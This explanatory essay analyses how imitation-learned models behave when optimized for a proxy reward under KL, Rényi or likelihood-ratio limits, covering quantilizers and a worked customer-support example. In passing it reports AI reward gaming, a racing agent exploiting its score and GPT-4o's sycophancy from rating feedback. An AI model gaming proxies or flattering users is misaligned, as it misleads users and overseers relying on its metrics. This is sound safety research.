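# What happens to imitation guarantees when an imitator is optimized under a KL limit

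## The human, the imitator and the optimized policy

Imitation learning trains a model on records of situations and the actions people took in them, so that it learns to predict the action from the situation. The model then acts by sampling from its predictions. In reinforcement learning, the system tries actions, and training shifts it toward those that earn a high numerical reward. Developers of language models commonly combine the two methods. They first train a model to predict human text, then optimize it for a reward while keeping it close to the original model. They usually measure closeness with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which quantifies how far one probability distribution is from another.

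Designers keep the optimized system close to the starting model partly for safety. If the starting model behaves like decent people, a system that stays near it should behave roughly like them. But the starting model only approximates those people, and the limit applies to the distance from the model. How much of the guarantee still holds depends on how the designers measure distance and where the approximation is wrong.

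### Three distributions

Customer support is a convenient example because assistants that learn from human support chats already exist. *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a field experiment at the Chinese retailer Alibaba, describes one that the company developed in 2023 for after-sales service on its Taobao platform. Alibaba trained the assistant on service chats, order details and customer information. During a chat, it shows the human agent a diagnosis of the problem with the order and a proposed solution. The agent can send the suggestion with one click, edit it first or ignore it, and the customer sees only what the agent sends.

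In a simpler hypothetical system, a company trains a model on its support staff's replies, lets it answer customers with no agent in between, and then optimizes it for customer ratings. This system involves three policies, which are rules that give each possible action a probability in each situation.

- The **human distribution**, τ, holds the probabilities with which the staff themselves would give each reply. Nobody knows it exactly. The company has a finite log of chats, and many situations appear in it once or never.
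- The **imitator**, β, is the model that the company trained to predict the staff's replies.
- The **optimized policy**, π, is what comes out after the company has tuned the imitator for ratings.

The letters come from *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024), where they stand for "trusted", "base" and "proposed". "Trusted" means only that the humans can be relied on to avoid the particular bad outcomes at issue. They may be fallible in many other ways.

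The company also has a goal, such as solving customers' problems honestly and at reasonable cost. This is the **true utility**, V. The company cannot compute V for each chat, so it optimizes a **proxy reward**, r̂, that it can compute, such as the customer's star rating or a model's prediction of that rating. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) write the proxy as the true utility plus an error term, and argue that a reward learned from human feedback always contains some error because the data are limited and the people who supply them have biases.

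### Why anyone optimizes an imitator

The company could stop at β for the sake of safety. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) argue that imitators probably don't pose the most extreme risk, human extinction. They point out that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few humans who did would accept extinction. A model that did both would therefore be an extremely poor imitation of a person and easy to tell from one. By the same reasoning, if the staff at a support desk practically never insult customers, a good imitator of them practically never does either.

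The safety argument depends on the imitation being good. David Krueger, an AI researcher, has argued that "accomplish X optimally" is often a simpler concept than "accomplish X as a human would", so a learner that favors simple explanations might learn the wrong one. Cohen and Hutter reply that a predictor has to fit all of its data, and that even very thorough human effort is easy to distinguish from optimal planning. They also answer five other arguments of this kind, but keep the qualifier "probably" in their paper's title. In *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022) prove a theorem for one special design, an imitator that can query the human demonstrator. If an event would have been unlikely with the demonstrator acting throughout, its probability with the imitator acting has an upper bound. Ordinary language models do not work this way, so the case for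 their safety as imitators still depends on arguing that they imitate humans well enough.

The company gives up capability by stopping at β. According to *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), there is no reason to believe that pure imitation generalizes beyond the capability of the people imitated. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) prove a version of this for an idealized setting in which several experts answer the same questions and the model learns from unlimited data. The trained model reproduces the average of the experts' distributions, so its expected reward is the average of theirs and cannot exceed the best expert's.

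Zhang and colleagues found an exception in the same work. They trained chess models only on games by players below a rating ceiling, then varied the sampling temperature, which controls how strongly the model favors its most probable moves. Near temperature zero, where the model almost always plays its top move, the models with ceilings of 1000 and 1300 reached a rating of about 1500. They explain that different players blunder in different ways, so choosing the most common move acts as a majority vote that leaves the blunders out. The model with a ceiling of 1500 did not beat its ceiling, which they connect to a lack of diversity in its data. So an imitator can play better than any one of the players it learned from, though in these experiments only by avoiding mistakes that differ from player to player. A model at temperature zero also no longer samples from β, so even this gain comes from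 departing from plain imitation.

At the other extreme, the company could ignore the staff and only maximize the reward. This has worked poorly in the past. Cohen and colleagues describe a simulated humanoid that was supposed to learn to walk but learned crazy locomotion instead, and Kwa and colleagues cite an agent that earned a high score in a racing game without completing the course. In both cases, the system learned behavior that earned far more reward than it should have.

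User ratings have the same weakness. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a model behind ChatGPT, and the new version was sycophantic, meaning excessively flattering and agreeable. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* attributes this to too much focus on short-term feedback. A later post listed several changes that may have combined to cause the problem, including an additional reward signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI called this an early assessment, and it does not isolate the effect of the ratings. But it shows that a major developer has optimized for much the same signal as the imaginary support desk.

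Optimizing an imitator within a limit is meant to get some of the benefits of both imitation and optimization. One such design, the quantilizer, picks at random from the top-scoring fraction of the imitator's actions. *New paper* (2015), a notice from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes it as potentially "more useful than a digitized human", because the utility function can lead it to good outcomes in novel ways while the human distribution steers it toward safer and more predictable strategies. Best-of-n sampling draws n replies from the imitator and keeps the one with the highest score. KL-penalized reinforcement learning subtracts a penalty from the reward for distance from the imitator. Kwa and colleagues say this penalty is meant to keep the policy within a distribution like the one it was trained on, where the reward model's errors are ideally small. The approach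 loses some of the benefit of optimization because, as Cohen and colleagues note, it forgoes optimal policies.

### Measuring the distance

Suppose that a parcel is late, and that only two replies are possible. The model can explain the delay and the customer's options, or it can promise an immediate refund that the company's rules do not allow. Let the staff make the promise once in 1,000 such chats, the imitator once in 100 and the optimized policy once in 5. (These figures are invented, as are the ratings further down.)

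**Total variation** is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any one event. Between π and β it is 0.20 − 0.01 = 0.19.

The **likelihood ratio** of an action is its probability under one distribution divided by its probability under another. The ratio π/β is 0.20/0.01 = 20 for the promise and 0.80/0.99 ≈ 0.81 for the explanation. A likelihood-ratio cap M guarantees that π gives no action more than M times the probability that β gives it. The lowest cap this policy satisfies is 20.

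**KL divergence** averages the logarithm of these ratios:

KL(P||Q) = Σ P(x) log(P(x)/Q(x)),

where the sum runs over all actions x. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. In the example,

KL(π||β) = 0.20 × ln 20 + 0.80 × ln 0.81 ≈ 0.60 − 0.17 = 0.43 nats.

Cohen and colleagues interpret this number by imagining an auditor who sees replies from π and wonders whether π or β wrote them. The KL divergence is the average evidence for the right answer that one reply supplies. Evidence from separate chats adds up, so ten independent chats like this would give 4.3 nats, or odds of about 70 to 1. For the same reason, a limit on KL for each word is quite different from a **KL budget**, a fixed limit for a whole conversation or episode, which a policy can use evenly or all at once.

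The same calculations for the human and the imitator give a very different picture.

| Measure | Human τ and imitator β | Optimized policy π and imitator β |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 0.009 | 0.19 |
| Likelihood ratio for the promise | 10 (β over τ) | 20 (π over β) |
| KL, averaged over the actions of τ or π | 0.0067 nats | 0.43 nats |
| KL, averaged over the actions of β | 0.014 nats | 0.18 nats |

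The imitator is less than one percentage point away from the staff in total variation, but its likelihood ratio to the staff is off by a factor of ten on the one harmful reply. Total variation is the relevant measure for everyday quality. The likelihood ratio matters for rare bad acts, because the expected harm from such an act grows in proportion to how often it happens.

### The two directions of KL

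The last two rows of the table differ because KL divergence is not symmetric. KL(π||β) is 0.43 nats and KL(β||π) is 0.18 nats. Each is an average over actions drawn from the distribution named first, so the two are sensitive to different mistakes.

The direction matters because the two stages of training control different divergences. Language models learn by next-token prediction. Given a stretch of human text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and its loss is minus the logarithm of the probability it assigned to the token that actually came next. Averaged over human text, this loss equals the entropy of the human distribution, which measures how unpredictable the humans are, plus KL(τ||β). If each of the two replies in the parcel example counts as a single token, the imitator's average loss is 0.0146 nats, of which 0.0079 is entropy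 and 0.0067 is KL(τ||β). Training the imitator cannot change the entropy, so a lower loss means a lower KL(τ||β). According to Cohen and colleagues, a small KL(τ||β) is typically all one can expect from training a model to imitate.

This average runs over what humans do, so it is barely affected when the imitator gives a little probability to something they never do. If the staff never made the promise but the imitator gave it a probability of 1 in 100, KL(τ||β) would be only about 0.01 nats, while KL(β||τ) would be infinite. Training penalizes the opposite mistake much more heavily: if the imitator gave zero probability to something the staff do even once in a million chats, KL(τ||β) would be infinite. The loss therefore pushes an imitator to give some probability to almost everything, including many things no human would do.

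The optimizer's limit, by contrast, is on KL(π||β), an average over what π does. This divergence becomes infinite as soon as π takes an action to which β gives zero probability. Cohen and colleagues consider this the strength of KL as a safety limit, because anything impossible under the base policy stays impossible under any policy at a finite KL divergence from it. The protection therefore depends on which actions have zero or near-zero probability under β, and training on next-token prediction does little to keep many actions that improbable. A designer also cannot bound KL(π||τ) by adding the two divergences, because KL divergence does not obey the triangle inequality.

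### Two errors

The parcel example contains two separate errors. The **imitator's error** about the human is the gap between β and τ. The model makes the promise once in 100 chats, whereas the staff make it once in 1,000. The **reward's error** about true utility is the gap between r̂ and V. Suppose customers rate the explanation 3.6 stars and the promise 4.8. On the same scale, the explanation is truly worth 3.6 but the promise only 1.0, because a week later the customer learns that no refund is coming. When the imitator answers, the average rating overstates the true worth by 0.04 stars, and the company might never notice. Under π, the average rating rises from 3.61 to 3.84 while the true worth falls from 3.57 to 3.08, so the gap grows to 0.76 stars.

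Removing either error changes the outcome. If β had matched the staff exactly, a policy under the same likelihood-ratio cap of 20 could have made the promise in at most 1 chat in 50, where π makes it in 1 chat in 5. If ratings had tracked true worth, optimization would have pushed the promise down. (With only two replies the example leaves out the gains from optimization. Among thousands of possible replies, ratings would also favor many that really do solve the problem.)

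The designs, theorems and experiments in this field differ in which error they expose. In chess, for example, the reward is winning, so any error must come from something other than the reward.

| Case | Error chiefly at issue | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Chained divergence bounds | Imitator's | If β is near τ and π is near β, how far can π be from τ? |
| Quantilizers | Both | If π does nothing more than M times as often as β, how much more harm than the human can it do? |
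| Best-of-n sampling | Both | How far from β does picking the top-scoring reply carry π, and what happens to true utility? |
| KL-penalized reinforcement learning | Both | What does a limit on an average permit for single, rare actions? |
| A Bayesian imitator under a KL limit | Imitator's | How large a KL budget does a near-optimal policy need when β is an ideal but uncertain predictor? |
| A language model playing a teacher | Both | Does a real model under a KL budget drift into behavior that its human data would hardly contain? |
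| Heavy-tailed reward errors | Reward's | Can the proxy reward climb without limit at almost no cost in KL, with no gain in true utility? |
| Imitator and reward from the same data | Both | Do the two errors fall on the same actions? |
| Chess, Go and Diplomacy | Imitator's | When the reward is known, what does staying near human play preserve? |

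## Chaining divergence bounds from human to imitator to optimized policy

Suppose the support desk has trained its imitator well, so that KL(τ||β) is small, and then optimized it under a tight limit, so that KL(π||β) is small too. The company still cannot conclude that the optimized policy stays close to the staff, because KL divergences do not add up along a chain as ordinary distances do. In their Proposition 1, Cohen and colleagues prove that both divergences can be arbitrarily small while KL(π||τ) is infinite.

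The proof uses a coin flip. The human, τ, always produces tails. The imitator, β, produces heads with a small probability, say 0.005, and the optimized policy, π, is an exact copy of the imitator. Then KL(π||β) is zero and KL(τ||β) is ln(1/0.995), or about 0.005 nats. But KL(π||τ) is infinite, because π sometimes produces heads and the human never does, which contributes the term 0.005 × ln(0.005/0).

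Since π and β are identical here, the failure comes from the imitator's mistake, not from optimization, even though that mistake barely increases KL(τ||β). *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (2026) contains a similar example. A policy can be within ε of the best KL-regularized policy in total variation and still have infinite KL from the reference model, if it gives probability ε to one response that the reference model never gives.

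The infinite divergence is less serious than it looks, because it requires the human's probability of heads to be exactly zero. If the human produced heads once in 10^100 tosses, KL(π||τ) would be only 1.1 nats. If the human never produced heads, KL(π||τ) would be infinite even if π and β produced heads only once in a trillion tosses, which would hardly matter to anyone. For safety, π(A), the probability that the optimized policy does some particular bad thing A, is more useful than the divergence.

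### The term that imitation training leaves alone

A short calculation locates the problem. For any action, the likelihood ratio π/τ equals π/β times β/τ. Taking logarithms and averaging over the actions of π gives

KL(π||τ) = KL(π||β) + E_π[log(β/τ)],

where E_π means the average over what π does. The optimizer's limit controls KL(π||β). The remaining term measures how much more probable the imitator makes π's actions than the human does.

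In the parcel example, where the harmful reply promises a forbidden refund, KL(π||τ) is 0.88 nats, of which 0.43 is KL(π||β) and 0.45 is the remaining term. Yet KL(τ||β), which the company worked to reduce, is only 0.0067 nats.

Imitation training acts on the same log ratio but weights it differently. KL(τ||β) is minus the average of log(β/τ) over what the human does. The imitator gives the promise ten times the probability that the human does, so the log ratio for the promise is 2.3. This ratio has a weight of 0.001 under τ and 0.2 under π. Optimization sets the weights under π according to proxy reward. When an act with high proxy reward is also one whose probability the imitator overstates, the average log ratio under π grows, even though the error would barely have affected the training loss.

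The term cannot be positive if β gives no action more probability than τ does. Two distributions that each sum to 1 can meet this condition only if they are equal, so an imitator that differs from τ must leave some probability unassigned. Cohen and colleagues prove that a KL limit relative to such an imitator also holds relative to the human. Their imitator asks for help with probability equal to the unassigned amount.

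### What a limit allows for one bad event

Let A be something the human never does in an episode but the imitator does once in a million episodes, so β(A) = 10⁻⁶. This error adds about a millionth of a nat to KL(τ||β).

Total variation obeys the triangle inequality, so a designer could chain the two stages by adding their total variations, but total variation hardly constrains rare acts. A limit of 0.1 lets π do A in 10% of episodes, however rare A is under β. An optimizer would also use that allowance badly. According to Cohen and colleagues' Theorem 2, when a policy maximizes an imperfect utility under a total-variation limit, only actions that are optimal under that utility gain probability. This holds even if β copies the human perfectly.

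A likelihood-ratio cap of M does much better. Adding up its limits on the actions that make up A, and then using the definition of total variation (TV), gives

π(A) ≤ M·β(A) ≤ M·(τ(A) + TV(τ,β)).

If β(A) = 10⁻⁶, a cap of 1,000 allows A in at most 0.1% of episodes. In the parcel example, every bound in the chain holds with equality. The cap is 20, and 20 × (0.001 + 0.009) = 0.20, which is how often π makes the promise.

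Usually the right-hand side is far looser than that, because total variation counts every difference between human and imitator, including the many unrelated to A. With a total variation of 0.009 and a cap of 1,000, the right-hand side is 9, which is useless as a bound on a probability. A designer who can't list the bad events in advance can only rely on an overall measure of the imitator's error, so the choice of measure matters a good deal.

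A KL budget is a much weaker protection. Gerchinovitz, Ménard and Stoltz (2017), in *Fano's inequality for random variables*, derive the bound

π(A) ≤ (K + ln 2) / ln(1/β(A)),

where K is the budget in nats. Their proof starts by merging all outcomes into two, "A" and "not A". Merging outcomes can only make two distributions harder to tell apart, so the KL divergence between the merged distributions is also at most K. Writing p for π(A) and q for β(A), that divergence is

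p ln(p/q) + (1−p) ln((1−p)/(1−q)).

The sum p ln p + (1−p) ln(1−p) is at least −ln 2, and the term −(1−p) ln(1−q) is never negative. So the whole expression is at least p ln(1/q) − ln 2, and rearranging gives the bound.

For a KL limit of 10 nats and β(A) = 10⁻⁶, the formula gives an upper bound of 10.69/13.82, or 77%, on the probability of A. Solving the two-outcome expression exactly gives 76%. A policy can reach this by doing A with probability 0.76 and otherwise acting as the imitator does when it isn't doing A. A limit of ln(10⁶), or 13.8 nats, is enough for a policy to do A every time.

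The 10-nat budget differs from the cap partly because it is a looser limit. A policy under a cap of 1,000 can have a KL divergence of at most ln 1,000, or 6.9 nats. But even with the budget reduced to 6.9 nats, a policy can do A 55% of the time. Holding A to 0.1% would require a budget of about 0.006 nats for the whole episode. By Pinsker's inequality, which bounds total variation using KL, a policy on that budget could move only about 5% of its probability away from β, which leaves very little room for optimization.

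Improving the imitator doesn't make the KL budget an effective limit on A either. If β(A) fell from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻¹², the cap of 1,000 would permit A a million times less often, but the 10-nat budget would still permit it 39% of the time. Holding A to 0.1% under 10 nats would require β(A) to be about 10⁻⁴³⁴⁶.

### Between an average and a cap

KL divergence averages the log ratio, whereas a cap limits its largest value. The Rényi divergences fill in the range between them. For an order α above 1,

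D_α(P||Q) = (1/(α−1)) · ln Σ P(x)^α Q(x)^(1−α).

The Rényi divergence of order α becomes the KL divergence as α falls toward 1, and it becomes the logarithm of the largest likelihood ratio, written D_∞, as α goes to infinity. Capping the likelihood ratio π/β at M is therefore the same as requiring D_∞(π||β) ≤ ln M.

Mironov (2017), in *Renyi Differential Privacy*, uses these divergences to measure how much a published statistic can reveal about one person's record. That problem resembles this one, because a privacy guarantee also has to hold for rare outcomes. He restates a result from earlier work, which in the present notation reads

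π(A) ≤ (e^D · β(A))^((α−1)/α),

where D is D_α(π||β). With α = 2 and D = 6.9 nats, the most that π can do A is the square root of 1,000 × 10⁻⁶, or 3.2%. (A limit at order 2 amounts to a limit on the chi-squared divergence.) So with the same 6.9 nats, A can reach 0.1%, 3.2% or 55% depending on the order.

| Limit on π relative to β | Highest π(A) if β(A) = 10⁻⁶ | Highest π(A) if β(A) = 10⁻¹² |
|---|---|---|
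| Cap of 1,000 (D_∞ of 6.9 nats) | 0.1% | 0.0000001% |
| D_2 of 6.9 nats | 3.2% | 0.003% |
| KL of 1 nat | 9.5% | 4.3% |
| KL of 6.9 nats | 55% | 27% |
| KL of 10 nats | 76% | 39% |
| KL of 13.8 nats | 100% | 53% |

Rényi divergences don't obey the triangle inequality, but Mironov proves a weaker version that mixes orders. One special case, for distributions that give positive probability to the same outcomes, is

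D_α(π||τ) ≤ D_α(π||β) + D_∞(β||τ).

A version for KL also follows from the identity above, since the average of log(β/τ) under π can't exceed its largest value. Another of Mironov's special cases puts the strict condition on the optimizer and asks less of the imitator:

D_α(π||τ) ≤ (α/(α−1)) · D_∞(π||β) + D_α(β||τ).

These inequalities chain the human to the optimized policy, but each contains a divergence of β from τ. A bound on that divergence limits how much more probability the imitator can give an action than the human does. Log-loss training, the usual next-token training, bounds only the divergence in the opposite direction, KL(τ||β). In the example with A, the divergence of β from τ is infinite at every order of 1 or higher.

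If the human had some tiny probability of A, the divergence would be finite, but the company still couldn't measure it. If A never appears in a log of a million chats, the company can't tell whether τ(A) is 10⁻⁷, 10⁻¹² or zero, so the ratio β(A)/τ(A) could be anything from 10 upward.

### Per-step limits and whole-episode limits

The figures so far treat both A and the limit as matters of a whole episode. In practice, developers often apply the penalty token by token. The probability of a sequence is the product of the probabilities of its steps, so the log ratio of a sequence is the sum of the log ratios of its steps. For a model that generates text token by token, this gives

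KL over the episode = Σ_t E_π[KL(π_t||β_t)],

where π_t and β_t are the distributions over the next step given everything so far. When an environment also responds, as a customer does, Cohen and colleagues define the episode's divergence by the worst case over those responses.

The experiments used budgets of 10 and 20 nats over episodes of 256 tokens. A budget of 10 nats per episode averages only 0.039 nats per token, but it is enough to raise the probability of a one-in-a-million course of behavior to 76%, because the policy can use nearly all of it on one early choice that determines the rest of the conversation.

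A hard limit on each step prevents a single large divergence, but the policy can still make a rare act likely over a whole episode. Suppose the policy could take an act A at any of 256 steps, and the imitator takes it with probability 10⁻⁶ at each. A limit of 0.039 nats per step lets π take A about 0.5% of the time at each step. The chance of at least one A over the episode is then about 73%, compared with 0.026% for the imitator. The total divergence allowed also grows with the length of the episode, and at 0.039 nats per step it passes 13.8 nats after about 354 steps.

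Caps also accumulate, by multiplying across steps. To guarantee a cap of 1,000 over 256 steps with the same cap on each step, a designer would have to set each cap at about 1.027. More generally, Mironov's composition theorem shows that Rényi limits of the same order add up over successive steps, even when each step depends on the results of earlier ones.

The imitator's error adds up in the same way. *The Coverage Principle* (2025) points out that KL divergence between whole sequences grows linearly with their length. A model that is 0.01 nats per token from its human data is 2.56 nats away over 256 tokens. With a divergence that large, the imitator could do something the human never does in up to 92% of episodes. So a good per-token loss, which is what developers usually see, guarantees very little about whole episodes.

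The episode sums also run over different conversations, human ones for KL(τ||β) and π's own for KL(π||β). Once π has steered a conversation to a point that no human transcript reaches, the imitation loss contains no term for what β would do next. The optimizer's limit still compares π with β there, even though β is extrapolating.

### How much imitation data a cap requires

Training on human data bounds the absolute probability of things humans never do, although it can't bound the ratio β/τ. If τ(A) = 0, merging outcomes as before shows that KL(τ||β) is at least ln(1/(1−β(A))), which is at least β(A). Under a cap of M, then, π(A) ≤ M·KL(τ||β). This is the only point where KL(τ||β), the direction that training controls, directly helps against a rare bad act.

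The company can't simply read KL(τ||β) off its training curve, because the loss also includes the staff's unknown entropy and so gives only an upper limit. What the company needs is a theorem about how fast the imitator's error shrinks with data, and Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, supply one. Behavior cloning is the standard name for training a policy to predict a demonstrator's actions. They measure the error by the squared Hellinger distance,

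D_H²(β,τ) = Σ (√β(x) − √τ(x))²,

where x ranges over whole trajectories, meaning complete sequences of situations and actions. (Some authors put a factor of ½ in front, which would change the bound below by a factor of two.) Foster and colleagues prove that with n demonstrated trajectories, and with probability at least 1−δ,

D_H²(β,τ) ≤ 2 ln(|Π|/δ) / n.

Here Π is the finite set of policies the learner chooses from, and |Π| is its size. The theorem assumes that Π includes the demonstrator's policy. The paper explains that it bounds Hellinger distance instead of KL divergence because log loss has no upper limit, and Hellinger distance allows a guarantee that doesn't depend on how large the loss can get.

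For trajectories that the human never produces, τ(x) is zero and the term in the sum is just β(x). So β(A) ≤ D_H²(β,τ), and under a cap of M,

π(A) ≤ 2M ln(|Π|/δ) / n.

To keep the same protection, the data has to grow in proportion to the cap. If the company chooses among a million candidate policies and accepts a 1% risk that the guarantee fails, it needs about 37 million demonstrated episodes to bound β(A) by 10⁻⁶, which a cap of 1,000 multiplies to 0.1%. A cap of 10,000 would require 370 million episodes for the same 0.1%. Under a KL limit of 10 nats, reaching 0.1% the same way would take more than 10⁴³⁴⁶ episodes. The figure of a million candidates is only illustrative. For linear policies with d parameters, Foster and colleagues get an error of roughly d/n from n episodes, up to logarithmic factors.

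With the Hellinger distance, a designer needs data in proportion to the cap M, whereas total variation would require data in proportion to M². According to one of Le Cam's inequalities, which Gerchinovitz and colleagues restate, total variation is at most about the unsquared Hellinger distance. An imitator with D_H² = 10⁻⁶ may therefore have a total variation of nearly 10⁻³. Multiplying that by a cap of 1,000 gives a bound of about 1, which guarantees nothing.

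Similarly, if the human does A very rarely, β(A) is at most (√τ(A) + D_H)². If the human does A once in a million episodes and D_H² is also 10⁻⁶, the imitator does it at most four times in a million.

The theorem is stronger than older theory would suggest, because it covers whole trajectories and episode length doesn't appear in it. In earlier analyses, a cloned policy could make a small mistake, land in an unfamiliar situation and then make bigger mistakes, so in the worst case the number of demonstrations required grew with the square of episode length. Foster and colleagues avoid this growth by comparing entire trajectories, provided that the total reward is normalized and the complexity of the policy class doesn't grow with episode length. They expect the second condition to hold for models that reuse the same parameters at every step, as transformers do. In their experiments with a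 simulated walker and an Atari game, the imitator's shortfall stayed level or shrank as episodes got longer. Performance on language generation was also largely independent of length, though they call those results more nuanced.

When the demonstrator acts at random, as people in effect do, the bound on lost reward shrinks only in proportion to 1/√n in the worst case. The Hellinger bound still shrinks in proportion to 1/n, so the limit on acts the demonstrator never performs does too.

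The assumption that Π contains the human's policy is more doubtful. No one has shown that any setting of a language model's weights reproduces a support team's behavior exactly. If none does, part of the error may remain however much data the company collects, and the cap multiplies that part as well. Foster and colleagues extend their main results to such cases but leave a thorough study of them to others. The data must also come from the situations in which the policy will act.

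### Where KL(τ||β) is enough

For a different purpose, KL(τ||β) is exactly the right quantity. Suppose the company maximizes average proxy reward minus λ times KL(π||β), and finds the best policy for that objective. Since the staff's own policy τ was among the options, the winner must score at least as well as τ. Dropping the winner's own penalty, which is never negative, leaves

E_π[r̂] ≥ E_τ[r̂] − λ·KL(τ||β).

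The optimized policy earns at least the human's average proxy reward, minus a small term for the imitator's error. If the imitator β gives reasonable probability to everything the human does, the optimizer can match the human's performance with little KL divergence from β.

Several recent bounds on regret, the shortfall in reward relative to some comparison policy, have this form. *Provably Efficient Policy-Reward Co-Pretraining for Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies a method that alternates between adjusting a reward function to favor the expert's behavior over the learner's and improving the learner on that reward. The learner starts from a cloned policy, and a KL penalty keeps each new policy near the previous one. In the paper's bound on the learner's regret relative to the expert, the starting policy contributes KL(expert||clone) averaged over situations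 the expert visits, which log-loss training reduces, divided by the number of rounds and the step size.

The bound also includes an error from the initial reward function, which good cloning does not reduce. Xu and colleagues identify this error as the main bottleneck and use it to explain why earlier experiments found so little benefit from cloning the policy first. They address it by deriving the initial reward from the cloned policy as well. The KL penalty in the algorithm they analyze keeps each policy close to the previous one, so it does not set a fixed limit on how far the policy can move from the clone over many rounds.

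*Provable Benefits of Regularization* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a fixed reference policy, which may itself be a clone. It compares the learner with the expert on an objective that penalizes each for its KL divergence from the reference, so KL(τ||β) enters the comparison through the expert's penalty. The error shrinks as the sum of two terms, one inversely proportional to the number of expert demonstrations and the other to the number of practice episodes. Earlier methods for general policy classes typically achieved only an inverse square root rate, though Zhou and colleagues caution that those results concern different objectives.

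A theorem in *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient* (2026) allows the comparison policy to be any policy, expert or not, that does only what the reference can do. The theorem requires that λ times the comparison policy's KL divergence from the reference, measured over whole trajectories, be below a bound that depends on the size of the rewards. When the human is the comparison policy, this condition again concerns KL(τ||β). The theorem also assumes that the set of candidate reward functions contains the true one, up to an offset that depends only on the starting situation. In *Demonstration-Regularized RL* (2023), the learner is penalized for KL divergence from a cloned policy, and the practice it needs to find an optimal policy is inversely proportional to the number of demonstrations.

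All of these results are lower bounds on performance, which require that β not miss what the human does well. An upper bound on harm requires that β not add much that the human would avoid. KL(τ||β) limits the total probability of such additions, but not how large that probability is relative to the human's.

In the parcel example, with λ set at one star per nat, the floor guarantees an average rating at most 0.007 stars below the staff's. The best policy under that objective averages 3.64 stars, compared with the staff's 3.60. It gets the higher rating by making the forbidden promise in 3.2% of chats instead of 0.1%, but the true worth of its replies falls from 3.60 to 3.52.

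A lower bound on average true utility can still allow disasters. If an episode's utility runs from 0 to 1, a policy whose average is within 0.01 of the human's could still get 0 in one episode out of a hundred.

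## Quantilizers on a learned human distribution

Of the limits compared so far, a cap on the likelihood ratio protects best against rare bad acts. The policy that earns the most proxy reward under such a cap is the quantilizer, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2015. Her paper's abstract describes the kind of system quantilizers are meant to replace, a maximizer that is told to make money on the stock market and ignores whether it causes a crash.

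### The definition and the cost bound

A q-quantilizer ranks the actions in a base distribution by proxy reward, keeps the top fraction q of the probability, and samples from that portion in the original proportions. With q = 1, it copies the base distribution. As q shrinks toward zero, it approaches a maximizer that picks the action with the highest proxy reward among those the base distribution can produce. Because q is a fraction of the probability rather than of the number of actions, a thousand bizarre plans that the base distribution almost never produces take up almost none of the top 1%.

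The optimized policy in the parcel example is a 0.05-quantilizer. The forbidden promise ranks first because it has the higher rating, but the imitator gives it a probability of only 0.01. The promise therefore fills one fifth of the top 5% and the honest explanation fills the rest, so the policy makes the promise in 1 chat out of 5.

Let t be the proxy reward at which the top fraction runs out. Then

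- π(a) = β(a)/q if a scores above t,
- π(a) = 0 if a scores below t,
- an action that scores exactly t gets whatever probability remains. (Actions that tie at t share it in proportion to β.)

No action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was under the base distribution. This is immediate for actions scoring above or below t. Actions scoring t or more have a total base probability of at least q, so if each received β(a)/q, their probabilities would sum to at least 1. The probability left for the action at t therefore can't exceed β(a)/q.

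Now let c(a) be a hidden cost, the amount by which an action is worse than its proxy reward suggests, and suppose it is never negative. Then

E_π[c] = Σ π(a)c(a) ≤ Σ (β(a)/q)·c(a) = E_β[c]/q.

A 0.1-quantilizer therefore has at most 10 times the expected hidden cost of its base distribution, and a 0.01-quantilizer at most 100 times. The designer doesn't need to know anything else about c. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to a large heap of apples with one rotten apple. Picking at random is very likely safe, even if you can't vouch for any particular apple, whereas picking as selectively as possible might leave only bad ones to choose from.

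### Why nothing beats it under a cap

Taylor also proved that the quantilizer is optimal in a specific sense. Suppose a designer wants a policy whose expected cost is at most 1/q times that of the base distribution, whatever the cost function turns out to be. This is the conservative cost constraint:

E_π[c] ≤ E_β[c]/q for every c that is never negative.

If the cost function assigns 1 to a single action a and 0 to every other action, the constraint reduces to π(a) ≤ β(a)/q. Since a could be any action, the constraint amounts to capping the likelihood ratio π/β at 1/q. The q-quantilizer maximizes proxy reward under this cap by giving the best action as much probability as the cap allows, then the second best, and so on until the probabilities sum to 1.

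On one reading of the theorem, from a comment in *Explained Simply Quantilizers*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, quantilization suits situations in which a safe policy is easy to specify but nothing is known about the cost except that it is never negative. A designer who knows more can often do better, because the constraint also covers cost functions that no one has reason to expect.

*Rényi divergence as a secondary objective* shows that an agent is also a quantilizer if it maximizes average reward minus a penalty proportional to D_∞(π||β), the logarithm of the largest likelihood ratio. If the penalty is KL divergence instead, the best policy is the base distribution reweighted by an exponential of the reward, and the likelihood ratio has no fixed cap.

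The theorem leaves the choice of q open. If q is too large, the quantilizer mostly returns mediocre actions. If it is too small, the only actions left may be those whose proxy reward is high because of errors in the proxy.

### Putting an imitator in place of the human

After its apples example, *Embedded Agency* asks where trusted distributions come from. The designer trusts the people, but the quantilizer has to sample from a model of them. The bound is therefore in terms of the model's distribution β, but the designer wants one in terms of the human distribution τ.

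Suppose that costs lie between 0 and C, and that the total variation between human and imitator is ε. Moving a total probability of ε from harmless actions to the worst ones raises the average cost by at most εC. Hence

E_π[c] ≤ (E_τ[c] + εC)/q.

This is the earlier cap bound, applied to a cost instead of a single bad event. Dividing by q multiplies both the human's own cost and the imitator's error by 1/q.

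If q = 0.01, C = 1 and the human's expected cost is 0.001, the bound is 0.1 for a perfect imitator. With ε = 0.01, the bound rises to 1.1, which is uninformative because no cost exceeds 1.

| Imitator's error ε | Bound at q = 0.1 | Bound at q = 0.01 | Bound at q = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 1 (vacuous) |
| 0.001 | 0.02 | 0.2 | 2 (vacuous) |
| 0.01 | 0.11 | 1.1 (vacuous) | 11 (vacuous) |

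At ε = 0.01, the imitator's error contributes ten times as much to the bound as everything the human does wrong.

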